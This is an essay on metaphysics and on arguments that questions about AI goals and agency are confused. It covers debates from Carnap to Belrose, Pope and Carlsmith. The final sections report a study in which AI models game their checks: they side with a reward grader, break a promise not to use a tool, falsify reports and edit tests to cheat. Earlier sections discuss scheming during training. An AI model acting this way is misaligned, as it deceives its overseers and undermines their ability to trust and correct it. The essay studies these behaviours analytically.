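Price, in *Carnap, Quine and the Fate of Metaphysics*, argues that Quine's reply to Carnap was not a defence of metaphysics, though many people took it as one. A traditional metaphysician wants to say, "I agree that it is useful to talk about numbers, but is it true that there are any?" Carnap ruled this question out, and Quine did not reinstate it. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, likewise concludes that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's main points "quite untouched".

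Price is right that Quine offered metaphysicians no special access to reality, but Quine's reply to Carnap gave them more than Price allows. Carnap treated a framework's usefulness as a reason to adopt it, never as evidence that the things in it are real. For Quine, the usefulness of numbers in physics supports belief in numbers much as the usefulness of electrons supports belief in electrons, so philosophers can give evidence about whether numbers exist. Most philosophers now accept the analytic-synthetic distinction, however, so Quine's more basic objection, which rejects that distinction, carries less weight with them.

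### Easy answers to hard questions

The American philosopher Amie Thomasson has revived Carnap's account of internal questions. Thomasson, in *Easy Ontology*, gives this argument:

1. There are two cups on the table.
2. If there are two cups, the number of cups is two.
3. Therefore, the number of cups on the table is two.
4. Therefore, there is a number.

Anyone can check the first step by looking, and anyone who understands the word "number" accepts the second. A similar argument starts with a red barn, infers that the barn has the property of being red, and concludes that there are properties. Thomasson also applies the method to tables. Some metaphysicians deny that tables exist but admit that there are particles "arranged tablewise", a phrase they use to cover everything that people ordinarily require of a table. Thomasson replies that anyone who knows how to use the word "table" may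 then infer that there is one.

Thomasson's opponents follow Quine in asking which overall theory is best and what has to exist for it to be true. She objects that this makes it mysterious how anyone could know the answer. Unlike most rival scientific theories, rival theories of what exists hardly ever differ in their predictions. Philosophers compare them for simplicity and explanatory power, but a theory that does better on one often does worse on the other.

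The philosopher Stephen Yablo thought such arguments felt like pulling a rabbit out of a hat. They do resemble the old attempt to prove God's existence from the definition of God, but Thomasson points out that adding numbers to our description of the table does not change what we say about what causes what, while adding God would. Her conclusion is also less dramatic than Carnap's early ones. She answers yes to the question about numbers, rather than calling it meaningless, and denies that anything deeper remains to be discovered.

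According to Dartmouth's *A Revolutionary Approach to Metaphysics* (2025), Thomasson's latest book, *Rethinking Metaphysics*, completes a trilogy on what exists and what determines the nature of things. Williamson (2026), in a review of the book, doubts that the arguments are as easy as they look. The inference about the barn relies on the rule that a thing has the property of being F if and only if it is F. Some properties do not seem to have themselves. For example, the property of being red is not red. Let R be the property of not having itself. By the rule, R has R if and only if R does not have R, which is a contradiction.

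Thomasson can restrict the rule so that it still covers red barns. But logicians have worked hard to find a good restriction, and several of their proposals conflict. The argument about cups is not affected in the same way. Under a similar rule for numbers, the number of cups equals the number of saucers if and only if we can pair them off exactly, and this rule does not produce the contradiction. Whether ontology is easy may therefore depend on what we are asking about.

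Williamson also thinks Thomasson's project risks defeating itself, since the claim that there are no deep metaphysical truths looks like a deep metaphysical truth. He defends explanation in metaphysics by comparing it to Newton's theory, which gained support by explaining the motions of planets and falling bodies with the same laws. He calls her approach "a degenerating research programme", but he expects its supporters to be untroubled by his review.

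### Whether ontologists speak different languages

In 1987 van Inwagen asked what one has to do to some objects to make them compose a further object. *Ontological Realism* (Sider 2009) describes some of the answers that followed. Universalists think nothing needs to be done, so there is an object made up of the coins in your pocket and the Eiffel Tower. Others require the parts to be fastened together. Nihilists deny that anything ever composes anything, so they believe in particles arranged chairwise but not in chairs.

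Hirsch and Warren, in *Quantifier Variance*, argue that universalists and nihilists both speak the truth, in different languages. The meanings of words depend on how people use them, so we should, where possible, interpret speakers so that their considered statements are true. The universalist's sentence "There is a chair in the room" is true in exactly the same possible circumstances as the nihilist's sentence "There are particles arranged chairwise in the room." If every sentence of each language has such a counterpart in the other, Hirsch and Warren see no sense in asking which language describes reality better.

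They add that neither side is speaking ordinary English. English speakers believe in trout and turkeys but not in "trout-turkeys", objects made up of a trout and a turkey. A universalist who claims to be using "there is" in the ordinary way is therefore wrong.

This test differs from verificationism. If two historians disagree about a past event that left no trace, no evidence will ever settle the matter, but Hirsch and Warren still count the dispute as genuine because the historians are describing different possible circumstances. A critic who uses the test has to apply it to one dispute at a time and show that the two languages match. The critic also has to rely on the notion of a possible circumstance, which Quine distrusted and Kripke helped to make respectable.

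Sider, in *Writing the Book of the World*, answers that some languages match the structure of the world better than others, even if they can express the same facts. He starts from the artificial word "grue", which applies to a thing if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. We could describe colours with "grue" and similar words, but "green", unlike "grue", marks a real similarity. Sider extends this idea to "there is". If one of its possible meanings fits the world best, nihilists and universalists can agree to use that meaning and will still disagree about what exists.

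The comparison with "green" is also the weakest part of Sider's answer. We prefer "green" partly because it helps us predict things like the colour of the next emerald. The languages of nihilists and universalists give the same predictions, so Sider has to rely on considerations such as simplicity, and Thomasson doubts that these can decide the matter. Marsh argues in *Is the Hirsch–Sider Dispute Merely Verbal?* that, by Hirsch's own standards, his disagreement with Sider is itself merely verbal.

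### Dummett on meaning and logic

Michael Dummett kept the link between meaning and verification but did not use it to dismiss metaphysics. He held that understanding a sentence means knowing what would entitle someone to assert it. His model was intuitionism, an approach to mathematics that explains a statement's meaning by what would count as proving it. Dummett wanted an account of meaning that stays close to how people use language, and he objected to the idea that a sentence could be true or false even if none of its users could ever tell which.

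Williamson observes that Dummett, unlike the positivists, saw how explaining meaning in terms of verification threatens classical logic. The law of excluded middle states that "A or not A" is true for every A. On Dummett's approach, the natural rule is that we verify "A or B" by verifying A or verifying B. Nobody can now verify that Napoleon had an even number of hairs when he died, or that he did not, so by this rule nobody can verify that the number was either even or not even.

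A follower of Dummett would not conclude that the number was neither, because denying "A or not A" means denying both A and not A, which is a contradiction. He would only refuse to accept the law of excluded middle as a general principle. An opponent may object that somebody could have counted the hairs. Schlick would have accepted this answer, but the count would presumably have shown how many hairs there already were, and a verificationist cannot simply assume that there was such a fact.

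Dummett concluded that disputes about whether reality is independent of our ability to know it are disputes about which theory of meaning is correct. He thought these disputes had content but that philosophers had misunderstood their subject. He therefore reinterpreted whole areas of metaphysics without dissolving them.

Williamson thinks the programme stalled largely because Dummett never developed working models for substantial parts of language outside mathematics. Extending the programme is difficult because a correct proof stays correct, while later evidence can overturn our grounds for saying that it rained last night. A successful model would also have given the programme only indirect support, and Dummett wanted something more decisive.

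Dummett also lost support because his discussions of the mind kept some behaviourist assumptions. Late in his career he listened in silence as younger colleagues rejected one interpretation of his view after another as "crude old-fashioned behaviourism". When they asked him what he thought, he answered that his view was probably the one they had been calling by that name. His failure to complete the theory leaves people with little reason to give up a law of logic, though it does not refute the theory.

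### Wittgenstein's present-day defenders

Several followers of Wittgenstein hold that philosophers abandoned his criticism without refuting it. Hacker calls metaphysics, understood as an investigation of the essential nature of reality, "an incoherent enterprise". He considers Quine's attack on the analytic-synthetic distinction superficial and denies that the difference between philosophy and science ever depended on Carnap's version of that distinction.

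Hacker also rejects the demand for surveys of usage. A chess master who says that the king moves one square at a time is not guessing, and neither is an English speaker who says that "he were in the field" is incorrect. The comparison works well for simple cases but is less convincing for "voluntary", on which Ryle and Austin disagreed. Hacker accepts that such disagreements are important data.

Paul Horwich, in *Wittgenstein's Metaphilosophy* (2012), blames many philosophical problems on misleading analogies between words and on the hope for simple theories like those of science. His work on truth provides an example. "Is true" looks like "is magnetic", so philosophers ask what truth consists in, as physicists asked what magnetism consists in. Horwich thinks we need the word "true" mainly for purposes such as endorsing everything in a letter without repeating it, and that to understand it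 we only have to accept that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and so on for other statements. This is a serious case for dissolving one question, but Horwich wants to give up traditional philosophical theories much more generally, and the example of truth is not enough to justify that.

Avner Baz defends ordinary-language philosophy against Grice in *When Words Are Called For* (2012). Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Philosophers ask whether she knows what time it is, and treat people's answers as evidence about knowledge. Baz points out that in daily life we have a reason for asking whether someone knows something, such as deciding whether to rely on her. Readers of the example have no such reason, because they already know the time and that the clock has stopped.

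Grice would say that a pointless question can still have a true answer. Baz replies that this assumes the word "know" has a meaning that settles the answer regardless of why anyone is asking, which ordinary-language philosophers deny. He is right that Grice's account of misleading remarks does not prove this assumption. But readers of philosophers' stories about knowledge generally seem to understand the question, and Baz has to explain why this is an illusion. His argument also applies only to philosophy that relies on such questions.

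In one important case, philosophers did answer a version of Wittgenstein's argument. In 1982 Kripke published an interpretation of the private language argument that does not rely on verificationism. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. She says that by "plus" she means addition. But she might mean "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her past answers fit both operations, and Kripke argued that no other fact about her settles which one she meant.

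Lewis replied that addition is a more natural operation than its rival, and that this helps to determine what she means. Sider later extended the same idea to "there is". According to Williamson, something like Lewis's solution became widely accepted, while most Wittgensteinians denied that Kripke had captured Wittgenstein's argument. They may be right about that, but other philosophers did address the problem Kripke raised.

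### Metaphysics in the service of science

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross attack much of current metaphysics for paying too little attention to science, whereas Hacker thinks philosophers have become too impressed by it. Ladyman and Ross would take a new metaphysical claim seriously only if it helped show how two or more scientific hypotheses, at least one of them from fundamental physics, explain more together than separately.

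Ladyman and Ross criticize the habit of picturing the world as tiny things that bump into one another. Lewis, for example, suggested that everything in our world depends on the qualities of individual points and how those points are arranged in space and time. But in quantum mechanics, the joint state of two entangled electrons does not follow from their separate states. A metaphysician who ignores this may produce a consistent theory, but Ladyman and Ross see no reason to think it describes our world.

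They call their position verificationist, but they do not claim that the theories they reject are meaningless. They think such theories are not worth pursuing as accounts of reality, and they present their standard as a policy for inquiry, much as Carnap presented his empiricism as a proposal. They also argue for a metaphysical theory of their own, on which physics describes a structure of relations that is more basic than any individual objects.

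Their standard, that a metaphysical theory should unify scientific hypotheses, would still exclude a great deal. Van Inwagen's argument about free will does not do this, yet people have reasons to care whether it is sound. A philosopher who thinks there are other good reasons to believe a metaphysical theory can reject the standard without contradiction.

Williamson accepts part of their complaint, though he defends metaphysics as a science in a broad sense. In his review of Thomasson, he admits to being unenthusiastic about most of the metaphysical theories she criticises. He suggests that the main problem with these theories is that they are not scientific enough, because they are too loosely constrained and too closely fitted to particular data. Ladyman and Ross would take the missing constraints from physics, while Williamson would also look to logic and mathematics.

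## Claims that questions about AI agency are confused

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in *Mind*, which Ryle edited. It opens with the question "Can machines think?", which Turing later calls "too meaningless to deserve discussion". People have dismissed questions about machine minds ever since. Recent dismissals concern whether AI systems have goals and whether they are agents (roughly, things that act to achieve their goals).

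### Turing's game and Ziff's robots

Turing had no general test of meaning. He pointed out that if common usage fixed the meaning of "think", an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which he found absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

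Turing's shift from asking whether machines can think to asking how well they play the imitation game resembles what Carnap called explication, the replacement of a vague concept by a more precise one. But the new question did not satisfy everyone who had asked the old one. When Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a five-minute version of the game in 2025, interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and people still argued about whether such systems think. Turing had allowed for some of this disagreement by acknowledging that there is a mystery about consciousness, which he said nobody needs to solve to find out how well a machine plays the game.

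In "The Feelings of Robots" (1959), the American philosopher Paul Ziff argued from ordinary usage that a robot cannot feel tired, however it behaves, because only living things can literally have feelings. A robot can break down, but we do not say that it dies, because it was never alive. Ziff added that engineers could program a robot to act tired after lifting a feather but not after lifting a ton, so we could learn about the engineers from its behaviour but nothing about how the robot feels.

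J. J. C. Smart replied the same year that if the Genesis story were literally true, Adam and Eve would be artefacts but would still have feelings. Like Malcolm's argument about dreaming, Ziff's first argument is weak because it depends on what a word has to mean and tells us little about the things themselves. His second argument depends on a fact about robots that has since changed. Engineers now train AI systems on many examples and often cannot predict what a system will do. This removes Ziff's reason for ignoring the behaviour, though it doesn't show that any AI system has feelings.

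### Explaining why a question seems real

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thought that critics of this kind usually stop too soon. In *Dissolving the Question* (2008, available on GreaterWrong), he discusses the old puzzle of whether a tree makes a sound if it falls where nobody can hear it. A critic can show that the two sides expect the same observations and declare the dispute pointless. Yudkowsky agrees with that verdict, but he thinks it leaves unexplained the psychological fact that the question still seems to need an answer.

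Yudkowsky's own explanation uses a simple picture of how a brain might classify things. In it, a network has one unit for "the air vibrates", another for "someone hears it", and a central unit for "sound" that connects to both. The central unit is a useful shortcut because the two features nearly always occur together. In the empty forest, we know the state of both outer units, but nothing determines whether the central unit switches on. Yudkowsky suggests that we experience this as an unanswered question about the tree.

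Yudkowsky distinguishes explaining how a brain produces a confusion from explaining why people might benefit from it. For example, even if our ancestors had more children when they believed in free will, that would not explain how a brain produces the belief. Carnap's suggestion that metaphysicians are expressing a feeling about life also fails Yudkowsky's test, because it gives them a motive without explaining how their brains produce the confusion.

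The test is demanding, but passing it would not prove that a question is empty. Even if psychologists one day explained in detail how people come to wonder whether there are infinitely many primes, the answer would still be yes. Yudkowsky's case against the question about the tree also depends on his earlier step of showing that the disputants agree about everything that happens in the forest. Dissolving a question about an AI's goals would likewise require showing that the disputants agree about everything the AI would do, but they usually disagree about that.

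### Goals as patterns in behaviour

The most developed dismissal of this kind is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. It discusses scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can later pursue goals its developers never intended. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had discussed a "counting argument" for expecting this. The argument is that many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. Since there are more ways to be a schemer, training will probably produce one.

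Belrose and Pope answer with a parody about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A network trained on 992 pairs could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the remaining 99,999,008 pairs and still fit its training data perfectly. Almost all of these ways of answering get most of the remaining sums wrong. By the logic of the counting argument, the network should therefore fail on new sums, but in fact such networks learn to add.

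The computer scientist Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad solutions exist by deliberately training image classifiers that scored almost perfectly on their training data but no better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training avoids such solutions. Belrose and Pope conclude that we cannot simply count the possibilities and assume that each is equally likely. That assumption, which philosophers call the principle of indifference, gives contradictory answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities.

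A defender of the counting argument might say that goals are a special case. The philosopher Michael Huemer applies the principle of indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the rest. Perhaps an AI has a "goal slot", separate from the machinery that works out how to achieve the goal, and the contents of the slot explain everything the AI does. Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are fundamental.

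Goal reductionism holds that talk of an AI's goals only classifies patterns in its behaviour. On this view, training gives the AI many habits that different situations bring out, and people may find it convenient to sum these up as a goal. This is close to Ryle's view of the mind. Someone who has described all the habits and asks where the goal is would be making the same mistake as Ryle's visitor, who has seen the Oxford colleges and asks where the university is.

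Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes plans for operations and a second program picks the one it scores as least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. An engineer would say that this system has an objective. Belrose and Pope expect that if it considered vastly more plans, it would find ones that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as having staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate. They do not expect it to start blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery. They conclude that goal realism rests on "a trick of language", in which the word "objective" leads readers to imagine that the system wants something.

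Belrose and Pope also draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. In a pond where nearly all small black dots are flies, both aims feed the frog equally well, so natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he should instead have given up the assumption that the frog has one exact aim. In their view, evolution and AI training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

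This last step is the weakest, as an experiment with a simple video game shows. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI ran to the right and ignored it. "It is after the coin" and "it is going right" fit its training equally well, just as "flies" and "dots" describe the frog, but the two descriptions of the AI implied different behaviour once the coin was moved. A reductionist can accept this, since both descriptions are about behaviour, but she then has to say what determines how the AI will behave in situations its training did not include.

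Belrose and Pope acknowledge that they have no complete answer. They list as open questions which patterns will have more influence in unfamiliar situations, and how different patterns affect an AI that acts over long periods. People worried about scheming ask much the same questions. Belrose and Pope therefore reject one description of the problem but keep most of the problem, whereas Carnap thought that no part of the question about the Nothing would remain.

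Two passages come closer to verificationism. One dismisses goal realism as leading only to "unfalsifiable speculation". The other, a footnote, argues that an AI's goal cannot change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation, since otherwise the change would have no practical consequences. The footnote resembles Schlick's argument about a nucleus inside the electron that has no effects, and it is plausible for the same reason. But it does not support the charge of unfalsifiability. A schemer would behave differently from an honest AI in some possible situations, which is why people worry about scheming.

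### Replies to goal reductionism

In his reply, Carlsmith pointed out that his arguments assume that an AI is goal-directed and concern which goals it is likely to have. He did not consider this assumption innocuous and had argued for it elsewhere. He also gave an everyday example of goals explaining behaviour. He buys a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York, and he has in mind both the goal and how the ticket will help him achieve it. If an AI plans in this way, he thinks, its goals are more than a convenient summary of its behaviour.

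Carlsmith also defended a cautious version of the counting argument. If we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it seems reasonable to give substantial weight to Chinese food. Suppose the town also has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, and we find out that Bob recently went golfing. We would learn little from this about where he ate. Carlsmith likewise thinks that networks' success at addition need not be much evidence about which goals training favours. He would change his mind if someone showed that training actively disfavours schemers.

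Carlsmith's reply treats the nature of goals as a question with consequences. He agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems have goals only in a thin, deflationary sense. By Chalmers's test, his dispute with his critics is not merely verbal, since they would still expect different things of future systems after agreeing on how to use "goal". Belrose later explained that the section on goal realism was a fallback argument, meant only for readers who still accepted some form of the principle of indifference. The main case against the counting argument therefore does not need goal reductionism.

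Other critics complained that goal reductionism revives behaviourism, which psychologists had good reasons to abandon. One reply from Belrose and Pope's side was that behaviourism suits AI better than it suits people, because the equations used in training directly make some actions more likely and others less likely. That is true of actions that occur during training, but the equations work by changing numbers inside the network that also affect what it does everywhere else. Putnam's objection to behaviourism applies here. His X-worlders feel pain but never show it, and a schemer in training would similarly behave as if it shared its developers' aims. We would have to look at what causes its behaviour to find out that it does not share them.

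### Suggestive names and natural kinds

The alignment researcher Alex Turner made a more limited complaint about language in *Dreams of AI alignment*. He quotes "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", a memo from the 1970s in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". Calling something "UNDERSTAND" makes it look as if the program understands before the programmer has shown that it does. McDermott recommended a neutral label such as "G0034", so that programmers would have to convince people that G0034 implements part of understanding.

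Turner thinks that arguments about AI risk often have the same fault. Carnap made a similar complaint about the metaphysicians' word "principle", but he concluded that their sentences were meaningless, while Turner objects that certain conclusions lack support. Turner's objection is easier to defend, and anyone can test an argument for this fault by rewriting it without the suspect word and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it does not, the conclusion may still be true for some other reason.

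The word "agent" may also suggest too much. The philosopher S. J. Beard argues that agency is not a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects divisions in the world and not just human interests. Beard compares "agency" to "money" and "weed", which are useful words for things with no common nature. The argument draws on Derek Parfit's view that whether someone is still the same person is really a question about other facts, such as what she remembers. Beard thinks that questions about a system's agency are likewise questions about how it processes information, makes decisions and acts on them.

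Beard mainly worries that people who treat agency as a natural kind also assume that every real agent is moving toward an ideal of ranking all outcomes on a single scale and always picking the best. The usual argument for this assumption is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and end up with what she started with, minus the money. Supposedly, only agents with a consistent ranking are safe from this.

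Beard replies that an agent can be safe without ranking everything. Suppose I would rather be a good writer than a bad one, but have no preference between writing and law. Someone might persuade me to exchange a career as a good writer for one as a lawyer, and then exchange that for a career as a bad writer, since I have no preference at either step. I can avoid this by giving up what I have only for something strictly better, without deciding whether law is better than writing. This is a good objection to the claim that every agent must have a complete ranking, but it leaves open whether the AI systems people build will come close to having one.

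Whether agency is a natural kind matters less than Beard's argument may suggest. In discussion, Beard granted that "natural kind" may not be a natural kind either, because our interests partly determine which boundaries we count as clear. One commenter added that, by Quine's standards, a concept is justified if it is useful in science, as many concepts in biology are. Beard also denies that a different view of agency would make AI safe. The argument then amounts to a recommendation to study the underlying facts, much as Austin recommended studying excuses instead of freedom.

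Many alignment researchers use "confused" in a way that neither Carnap nor Austin would have recognised. They mean that we lack the concepts to answer an important question, and so they start a research programme. Carnap used the diagnosis to end research programmes, because he meant that there was no question to answer. *We are confused about agency*, a post from the same online community as Yudkowsky's essay, examines the slogan in its title, which people often cite as a reason to delay building advanced AI until mathematicians have done more work.

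The post argues, with about 65% confidence, that "confused" is the wrong word. Statistics, economics, game theory and other fields already offer powerful concepts for describing agents. Its author compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles and many different mechanisms. He or she prefers to name particular confusions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. When a commenter asked which of some twenty things are agents, the author accepted a dog, an ant swarm and the company Amazon, rejected evolution by natural selection, and said that a thermostat is a very weak agent or not one at all. On this view, "agent" names a cluster of similar things and needs no sharp definition.

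Another commenter replied that people could have said the same about space and time before Einstein, when physicists had many equations that used both concepts successfully. The author answered that Einstein was responding to a definite problem about the speed of light, and that nobody has given a reason to expect a theory of limited, real-world agents as elegant as relativity. Both points are fair. Einstein could reform the concept of simultaneity because he had a specific test for applying it, and most discussions of agency have no equivalent test.

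### A test of what a model pursues

Researchers have recently devised a test for one question about what an AI system pursues. Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it expects the grader to reward. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The case resembles Fodor's frog, with the developers' intended goal corresponding to the flies and the grader's approval to the black dots.

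Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about the grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which such beliefs affect what the model does. A capable model may recognise a prompt stating the grader's preferences as a test, so they instead trained models further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers describing those preferences. The documents never described an AI acting on the preferences, so a model could not simply copy the behaviour.

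In early trials, the researchers described the preferences of only one party, and this did not work. A model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law requires a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. They therefore set two parties against each other. In one version the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other version the preferences are reversed. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

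R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers mostly reported the difference in log-odds, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)), which can still show a change when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party each time. The version trained to please the grader, for example, showed a difference of 81 percentage points when users were the rival party. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing bias towards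 the grader. That explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result.

They then tested four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the models' choices increasingly favored the grader as training went on, whether the rival was users, the leadership or European law. This increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

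Coding style matters little, so the researchers also used documents about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was then given a task it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often models from early and late in the run broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
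|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, gave a similar pattern. The method also identified models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding problems until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short problems, the average difference in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

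This evidence has limits. The o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the invented documents also creates a new model, which may differ from the original in more than its beliefs about the grader. If the method found no reward-seeking in another model, that could mean either that there was none or that the documents had failed to work.

A goal reductionist can accept all of these results, because the researchers define reward-seeking by how a model would behave if its beliefs were different. The results are harder to reconcile with Belrose and Pope's claim that it is easy to predict an AI's goals from its training data. Pleasing the grader and following the developers' intentions can fit the same data equally well, and it took an experiment to tell them apart. Questions about inner aims can also be testable. Pauli thought that nobody could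 test Einstein's views about unmeasured particles, but in both cases researchers found a way to test the question by finding a situation where two hypotheses that had always made the same predictions make different ones.

Other evidence comes from inside the models. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of the grader, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its scores in training. This counts against the idea that talk of goals is always just a summary of behaviour. It does not prove goal realism, since a system can represent something without aiming at it, as a ship's navigation system represents rocks.

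None of this shows that the o3 models were scheming. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might do so to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. Only the second kind of model would be a schemer. The definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both kinds, because they behave the same way while a grader is present. They could behave differently once they believed that graders no longer had power over them, so even this question about a model's aims may be testable by experiment.
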